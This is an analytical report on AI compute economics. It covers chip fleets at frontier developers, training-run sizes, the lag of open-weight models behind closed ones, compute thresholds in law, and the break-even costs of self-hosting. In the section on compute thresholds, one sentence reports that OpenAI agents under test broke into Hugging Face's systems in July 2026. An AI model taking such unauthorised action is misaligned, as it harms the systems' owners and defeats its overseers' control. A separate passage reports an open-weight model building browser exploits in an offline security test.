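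Small developers therefore need a backer or a much cheaper research programme. Investors have financed large losses because revenue has grown so fast. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Companies without such growth have a weaker case for funding. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

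MiniMax and Z.ai had research compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million, respectively, a small fraction of OpenAI's. Even so, research compute made up 58% of Z.ai's total spending in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). Compute for research and serving together accounted for 57–70% of 2025 spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai.

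## Who trains frontier models: models, chips and access to compute

Few AI developers publish accounts, and the amount a developer spends on compute does not show how many chips the money bought. Counts of chips and models cover more organisations than published accounts do. Five US companies probably use more computing power than any other AI developers, but the best models from other developers are only a few months behind theirs.

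### Chips in use at five developers

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many chips these five companies were using at the end of 2025. It counted the chips each developer uses for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. It compared different chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For example, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

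| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure has the best support, because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power to chips by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing about three months for installation, and dividing the power by what each type of server draws. As a check, it also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and typical rental prices, which gives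 1.64 million. By the power method, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them because many are Amazon's and Google's own designs. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so it is plausible that Anthropic had more than a million in total.

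Google and Meta use much of their enormous chip fleets outside their frontier laboratories. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta runs its advertising and content recommendations on the same kinds of chips. Outsiders have to guess each laboratory's share, so Epoch AI cannot tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. SpaceXAI's estimated range is narrow because most of its chips were in two known data centres in Memphis. It has since agreed to rent Anthropic one of those data centres, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the ranking has probably changed.

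A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 39 days at 30% utilisation. OpenAI had enough chips for 17 such runs at once, if it had used them for nothing else, and even SpaceXAI had enough for six. For these companies, the total number of chips affects how many experiments they can do and how many users they can serve more than it affects the size of any one run.

### The rest of the world's chips

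Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded in May that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go into service, about 16 million were running, and the five estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. The remaining chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific software.

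The leading companies' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start with 20% of the total and grow their compute a third faster than the world does. They double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 for all renters, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

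Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

### Models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

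The first model that Epoch AI believes took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. By June of that year, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP from three trends: the size of the largest training run, the number of models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest in size. The projection was about 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The slow and fast scenarios gave 10 and 80 for 2027.

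The true number is probably below the middle projection, which assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, about 14 months later, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice as much. The assumed trend would have produced a sixfold increase. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP also suggests that the number is lower.

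Any count by developer is a list of estimates, because the companies with the largest runs publish the least. Among models whose developers disclose their size and training data, the training rule (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives the compute directly. The table sets some of them beside Epoch AI's estimates for the three closed models:

| Model | Developer | Country | Training compute (FLOP) |
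|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 9.4 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | United States | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |
| Grok-3 | xAI | United States | Above 10²⁶ (estimate) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | United States | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Apertus 70B | Public consortium | Switzerland | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | China | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 (non-profit) | United States | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

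Training DeepSeek V3 took about a third of the compute that the European Union treats as a sign of systemic risk.

### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Many developers with less compute release their models' weights, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough measure of how well these developers keep up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a closed model on public sale had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that stays comparable over time.

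| Open-weight model | Developer | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 175 |

The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo scored 323, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

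Estimates of the lag on other measures range from two to ten months. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average on its Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight* is a looser term than *open source*. Mozilla checked 16 notable releases, and none provided the information about training data that the formal definition of open source requires.

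A model's estimated lag can depend on the test used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind at its release in December 2024. On a composite of four benchmarks, SemiAnalysis gives DeepSeek V3 94.1 and GPT-4o, which was only seven months old at that time, 95.5.

*How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public questions may have leaked into training data, or developers may have tuned their models to the kinds of problems those tests contain. For a buyer with unusual work, the lag is therefore likely to be closer to the longer one.

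The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. In an offline test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 could still build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

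All of these measures compare only released models. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored about seven points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's own index, so the measures understate the gap to the best model in existence.

### Chinese developers and export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a variant of the H100, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The US government banned further sales of the H800 to China within about a year. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so they have access to somewhat more compute than China's 10% share of the global total.

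Little of the training that developers document uses Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to news reports, DeepSeek also trains on Ascend chips, but it has not disclosed this in its documents, so the survey cannot show how common the practice is.

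Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, about three months ahead of the best American one, even though China has much less compute than the US. This comparison overstates their position because the strongest US companies keep their best models closed. Amazon's Ergo shows that owning a huge number of chips doesn't guarantee a frontier model.

### Why catching up costs less than leading

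Better methods alone cannot explain a lag as short as three or four months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, four months of progress reduces it only by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 15 months to two years of such progress to match the leader's model. Followers must either have trained with nearly as much compute as the models they match, or learned something from the leaders.

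Anthropic's disclosure makes the first explanation more plausible than it looked a year ago. A company that can rent tens of thousands of chips for a few months can carry out a training run of less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The leaders spend more on experiments than on the run itself, and a follower that knows which approach worked can skip many of the failures. Sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. OpenAI released o1 without explaining how it was trained, and within months DeepSeek had built a comparable reasoning model and published its training method.

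Followers also learn from one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek published in 2024. The leading US companies rarely publish such details now, but their staff take what they know to new jobs.

The most direct way to learn from a leading model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples from R1 to train its student models, so the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting from Claude would be a very large training set. Anthropic has made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot, involving fewer exchanges. If the accusations are right, Anthropic bore part of the cost of developing the Chinese models.

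A developer cannot count on these savings. Z.ai and OpenAI used similarly small shares of their research compute on final runs, which suggests that Z.ai needed many experiments of its own. DeepSeek's student models fell well short of their teacher in science and programming, and the longer lag on private tests may partly reflect the same weakness. The leading developers can also close accounts, hide their models' reasoning or hold back their best models.

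Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, suggests another advantage for closed laboratories in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). They could use reinforcement learning on feedback from their own users, which developers that release their weights mostly never see. In an earlier Interconnects article, Lambert describes open models as always catching up, making a task cheap once it is achievable, when the best closed models have already moved on to more valuable tasks. He therefore sees the long-term gap as a matter of economics more than ability. A developer that always sells older capabilities has less revenue to pay for its next model.

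### Public and non-profit models

A few organisations train large models with no commercial aim and publish everything needed to repeat the work. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer. Mozilla notes that they published the weights, data and training code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle did the same with Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 put the cost of training that version, including its reasoning stage, at about $2.75 million, based on 1,024 H100s running for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour.

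These projects have produced competent models that researchers can study from the first training step. But Apertus used less than 1% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra, and Olmo 3 used about 0.1%. On the attainable-score curves for released models, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for a respectable score on most older benchmarks, but not on the long, difficult tasks on which frontier models now compete.

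### Universities

Most academic researchers have far less compute than Ai2. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal, Tian Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at three out of five or lower, and only about one in ten had access to chips such as the H100. The sample is small and not random, so the percentages are rough. They also found that four chips, with careful settings, could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in three days. The original run took the same time on 64 chips. Academics can therefore pretrain small models, but a run at the scale of Olmo 3 is beyond nearly all of them.

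An earlier and larger survey found less concern about access to compute. Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questioned more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry for *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023). More of them would have spent a bigger budget on people than on compute. But the survey asked largely about the years before ChatGPT, and many respondents worked on problems that need little compute. The smaller group of researchers who want to study how large models behave in training need much more.

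Governments have begun to supply researchers with some computing power. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on machines that agencies and companies contribute. In 2025, the foundation and Nvidia also committed $152 million to Ai2's open models. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. That is a lot for university research, but OpenAI had about 320 times as much computing power at the end of that year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of Isambard-AI for two years. The European Union has announced plans for sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The same run would take about 39 days on one of these sites if no one else were using it.

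### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute to decide which developers to regulate because developers know it before release and it has tended to rise with capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which partly closes the loophole for distilled models.

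California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a training run at the EU threshold costs about $19 million, a tenth of the cost of a run at 10²⁶.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, now wants the US compute threshold lowered. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said the company always regarded 10²⁶ as a starting point and has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers since June. McCandlish argues that a 10²⁶ threshold misses some highly capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, outside the rules. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect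 Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes it needs less compute for the same result. That is some evidence that the proposal is sincere, though a large company can also bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small one.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes that objection. In October, he attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written, warning that its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued on 30 November that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rule would burden small developers and help the best-funded ones.

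Both sides have a point about the compute threshold. Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ fits GPT-6 Astra but not most of the 2026 Claude models, which advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that compute. But a fixed threshold covers more models every year, and Epoch AI projects that even a 10²⁶ rule would cover hundreds by 2030. A revenue test like California's would answer most of Sacks's objection, because a start-up could cross the threshold without taking on the heaviest duties. It would not help with capable models from small or foreign companies, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that such models matter.

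Any compute threshold will miss some capable models. A distilled model can inherit much of its teacher's ability with a tiny fraction of the compute, and more run-time compute can improve a model after a regulator has classified it. The under-10²⁶ disclosure also complicates proposed international agreements to slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN worries that unmonitored developers may soon have enough compute to build dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

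### Will cost confine the frontier to a few firms?

The argument that compute will keep newcomers from the frontier has become weaker for single training runs but stronger for total compute. The price of one frontier run no longer excludes many companies, but a newcomer lacks the million chips that the leaders use to run experiments, generate training data and serve the customers whose payments fund this work. If OpenAI and Anthropic take a growing share of the world's chips, that gap will widen, and smaller developers may also have to pay more to rent chips.

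OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but flagship open-weight models still arrived two to six months behind the closed frontier in 2024, 2025 and 2026. This is the best evidence that compute alone does not decide which models lead, because if it did, the followers should have fallen further behind. Some of them may have done so in ways that public benchmarks miss, and when progress speeds up, the same number of months represents a larger difference in ability.

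On this evidence, cost confines the lead to a few US companies but does not stop others from following closely, though following is also expensive. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models and found only 23 that set a new open-weight record. The recent ones came mostly from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million on research compute in a year, which no university and few governments have matched.

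The followers depend on the leaders continuing to sell their best models. If a leader kept its strongest model for its own research, competitors could not distil from it and would not know what to aim for. Public comparisons would not show the change, and the measured lag might even shrink.

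## Who can run large models: reports from organisations that host their own

Anyone with a suitable machine can run an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the best closed ones. For most organisations, hosting a model costs more than buying the same model's tokens from a hosting company. Those that host their own anyway usually want control over their data or the model.

### Three ways to use a strong model

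Most customers pay a developer by the token, so they pay nothing when they are not using the model, and they can use the strongest models on sale. But the developer receives their data and decides when to change, retire or suspend the model. *From expensive closed-source AI factories to efficient open-source factories*, by Featherless AI, which sells access to open-weight models, refers to an 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable in 2026. A company that had built its products on Fable alone would have had to wait or switch to another model.

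Customers can also buy an open-weight model's tokens from a hosting company. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a firm that sells data on chip prices, reports that several popular open-weight models each had 18 to 22 providers in September 2026. The most expensive provider charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model. If one provider fails or raises its prices, the customer can move to another, though the new one may store the parameters with fewer bits or run less reliably.

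The second way is to rent chips and run an open-weight model on them. The organisation pays by the hour, whether the chips are busy or idle, and needs engineers to keep the service running. It can choose any open-weight model and keep the same version for as long as it likes. Its data stays on machines it controls, although they are in someone else's data centre.

Buying the machines gives an organisation the most control, since its data can stay on site and no provider can raise the rent. But it has to pay for the hardware in advance, and new models may need more than that hardware can provide. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), the Belgian research centre imec ran GLM-5.2 on a server with eight B200 chips. For Kimi K3, which came out soon afterwards, imec had to use eight B300s, which cost about 20% more.

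### Break-even for a trillion-parameter model

The French developer Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists the hardware needed to run it. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.06 TB. A server with eight H200 GPUs has 1.128 TB of memory, which leaves almost no room for users' conversations, so the model needs two of these servers or one with eight B300s. A version stored mostly in 4 bits takes up 610 GB and runs on eight B200s. Mistral reports that this version is just as accurate in the company's own tests.

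Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens. Dividing the monthly cost of a server by that price gives the number of output tokens at which the server pays for itself. EconoTimes put the rent of a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, and the B200 rate was $9.52. The table assumes 730 hours a month:

| Server | Monthly cost | Output tokens a month to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s, rented | $55,600 | 26 billion |
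| Eight B300s, rented | $63,400 | 30 billion |
| Eight GB300s, owned, at a very large cloud company's cost ($2.31 an hour each) | $13,500 | 6.4 billion |
| The same, plus one engineer at $120 an hour | $33,500 | 16 billion |

At 500 tokens per answer, 26 billion tokens is 53 million answers a month. Digital Matters gives a higher break-even point of 17,000 output tokens per second around the clock, or 45 billion a month. That implies the server rents for about $128 an hour, well above the $87 for eight B300s at EconoTimes' rate. Neither calculation includes the input tokens that a hosted service also charges for, so the true break-even points are lower.

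The rented B200 server would have to produce about 10,000 output tokens per second, day and night. Epoch AI's estimate for a full rack running Kimi K2.6, a model of similar size, works out at about 44,000 tokens per second for eight chips with short prompts, so the server is fast enough if it is kept busy. But imec cites published data showing that companies use only 15–22% of the capacity of chips that serve their own developers, and says that even well-run systems rarely exceed 25–35%. A server in use 20% of the time would have to produce about 50,000 tokens per second when running, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate.

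Coding agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, so they need a separate calculation. GLM-5.2 runs on the same eight B200s. Tech Jacks Solutions lists Z.ai's prices for it as $1.40 per million fresh input tokens, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. At these prices, the illustrative coding task that cost $6.84 with Fable 5.2 would cost $2.97, and the server would break even at about 18,700 tasks a month, or 850 per working day.

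Whether the server can handle so many tasks depends on how well it is set up. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for GLM-5.2* measured 10,382 tokens per second on each AMD MI355X chip, including cached input. If a B200 did as well, the server would break even at 76% of full use. imec got only 170 output tokens per second from its whole B200 server with 16 agents running. At that speed, the server would finish about 10,800 such tasks in a month of running continuously and would never break even.

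Ornn estimates that a five-year commitment for B300s costs 54% as much per month as a one-month rental, which would cut the break-even point for Mistral Large 4 to about 16 billion output tokens. But the commitment ties the renter to one kind of chip for five years, and short-term rents may also be falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks.

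### A model that fits on one chip

Hosting a smaller model is much closer to breaking even. Qwen3 Next has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and at 6 bits each they take up about 60 GB, which fits on one H100. The chip costs $2,000 a month at the October transaction price that EconoTimes reports, $2.74 an hour. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* lists the model's hosted price as $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Counting only output tokens, the chip breaks even at about 1.7 billion a month.

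Ornn puts the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with 5.1 billion active parameters, on a rented H100 at $0.27 per million output tokens at full use and $0.64 in its more cautious base case. If Qwen3 Next ran as fast, the H100 would have to be busy 23% to 53% of the time to match the hosted price. An office that uses its chip only during the day could fall just short of that, but could save money by also scheduling work overnight.

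Such models can be cheaper to run on older chips. Ornn puts the cost of running gpt-oss-120b on an A100, a chip from 2020, at $0.12 to $0.29 per million output tokens, less than half the cost on an H100. The two measurements came from different serving setups, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Models of up to 32 billion parameters, stored with fewer bits per parameter, can run on a smaller chip for about $500 a month on Google's cloud.

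### Why published payback times disagree

*If I Buy GPUs to Self-Host GLM and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that published payback times for buying chips vary widely, with some as short as two months. The most detailed study is *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* by Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025). They calculated the payback time by dividing the price of the chips by the monthly saving, which is the bill for the same number of tokens from a closed model minus the cost of electricity.

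Using their method and hardware prices, the last column of this table replaces the closed model with a hosted open-weight one. It uses the $0.60 and $2.50 listed for Kimi K2 itself, and Qwen3 Next's prices for the two smaller models:

| Model | Chips | Payback against Claude 4 Opus | Against GPT-5 | Against a hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 16 A100s, $240,000 | 9 months | 69 months | 26 years |
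| gpt-oss-120b | 2 A100s, $30,000 | 4 months | 31 months | 26 years |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1 RTX 5090, $2,000 | 9 days | 2 months | 22 months |

The calculated saving therefore depends most on what self-hosting is compared with. A company that replaces an expensive closed model with its own copy of Kimi K2 saves money mainly by changing models, and it could get most of that saving by using Kimi K2 through a hosting company, without buying its own chips.

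Pan and colleagues' other assumptions also shorten the payback. They leave out staff costs and assume that the chips run at full speed throughout office hours. They also assume that two thirds of all tokens are output, which costs more than input, although agents mostly process input. For small firms, they suggest a model like EXAONE, which can produce 127 million tokens a month on its gaming card, but they say these firms use fewer than 10 million. At 10 million tokens a month, the card would take more than two years to pay for itself, even against GPT-5.

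Hardware prices have since risen. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to the boom in data centres, which use the same memory as desktop machines. A 128 GB desktop computer from Framework launched at $1,999 in February 2025 and cost $2,459 by January 2026. Hosted prices held steady or fell over the year.

### Organisations that host their own models

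Chinese hospitals are the largest group of recent adopters. Dian Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that at least 300 had begun using DeepSeek's models since January 2025. Many run the models on site, which keeps patients' records in the hospital but makes the hospital responsible for security. The researchers warned that many hospitals lack the necessary defences, and that the models can give convincing but wrong medical answers.

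Banks and universities host their own models for similar reasons. A company can sometimes host a model whose weights are not public if the developer licenses it. HSBC, for example, agreed in December 2025 to run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, runs open-weight models on its own machines for German universities. Its chat service also offers OpenAI's models through an outside provider, and users choose which conversations to send there.

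Many companies use both open and closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026) cites an a16z finding that 37% of large companies were using five or more models, some open and some closed. Falconer, who works for the software company Confluent, thinks companies mostly want control over where their data goes, how the model behaves and what happens if a supplier disappears or changes its terms.

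But many companies that tried open-weight models have given more of their work to closed ones. The investment firm Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025 that open-weight models handled 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in the result. Falconer reports that spending has since been shifting gradually towards open-weight models.

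imec's test shows what an organisation gets for its money. It gave 64 coding tasks to several self-hosted models and to Claude Opus 4.8. The model that fits on one chip solved about a third of the tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each solved 40, or 62.5%, and Kimi K3 solved 86.4%, though its training data may have included some of the tasks, which are public.

The self-hosted models were much slower. With 16 agents running at once, GLM-5.2 took a median of 26 minutes per task and Kimi K3 took 38, roughly eight times as long as Claude did through Anthropic's service. The server could support up to 24 simultaneous agents with GLM-5.2 and 16 with Kimi K3. imec concludes that keeping data in the building and avoiding a supplier's usage limits are better reasons to buy the chips than saving money, which is probably not a good one.

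Spending on hosted models is also very uneven. imec cites figures of about $140 a year for the median employee, $7,300 at the 90th percentile and nearly $90,000 at the 99th. Renting eight B200s costs about $667,000 a year, as much as hosted models cost for seven or eight employees at the 99th percentile or nearly 5,000 median employees. It therefore makes sense for an organisation to look at its heaviest users before it considers a server.

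### Models on a consumer graphics card

Some models need no server at all. Epoch AI tracks the best models that run on a single top-of-the-range gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, and estimates that they match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The table shows three examples from its data, using scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions:

| Model on one card | Released | Score | Comparable frontier model | Released | Score |
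|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Medium | April 2024 | 33% | GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 47% | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74% | o1 | December 2024 | 75% |

The newest models in the series date from August 2025, so the lag may have changed. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use is probably longer.

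The practitioner Ahmad Osman forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he calls this forecast conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). That would be about a year and a half after GLM-5.2 came out in mid-2026, when it was not quite at the frontier.

Small models are already good enough for narrow tasks. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* lists two with 1.5 billion parameters each. Tencent's translation model does better than the largest systems, and VibeThinker, from the Chinese company Weibo, matches the previous generation of large commercial models on coding problems. Weibo spent $7,800 on the last stage of training, and other developers had paid an estimated $435,000 for the earlier stages. Small models can also read tens of thousands of scanned pages for a few dozen dollars.

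Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Most of the examples are also tasks with a clear right answer. Long tasks with many steps are different, as the one-chip model's results in imec's test show. Small models suit an organisation that can describe its task precisely and has examples to train on, but not one that needs a general assistant.

### Limits other than cost

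Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. They never sell some models, and offer others only to approved customers. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before they could use some of its newest models through its API. That September, Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate.

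Developers of open-weight models can also delay releasing the weights. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it sold access at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The weights are now public, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), so few organisations can run it.

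Some countries cannot get the chips. Many Chinese companies, limited by US export controls, have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that new restrictions are now closing off that route, which could leave more chips for American developers. Elsewhere the main problem is a lack of data centres. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

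Electricity can also be a limit, even in rich countries. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of the power they use. An eight-chip server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, more than an ordinary office room can supply or cool. A gaming card needs only a desktop computer and a wall socket, so a model of about 30 billion parameters may be the strongest that a hospital or school without a suitable data centre nearby can run without sending its data abroad.
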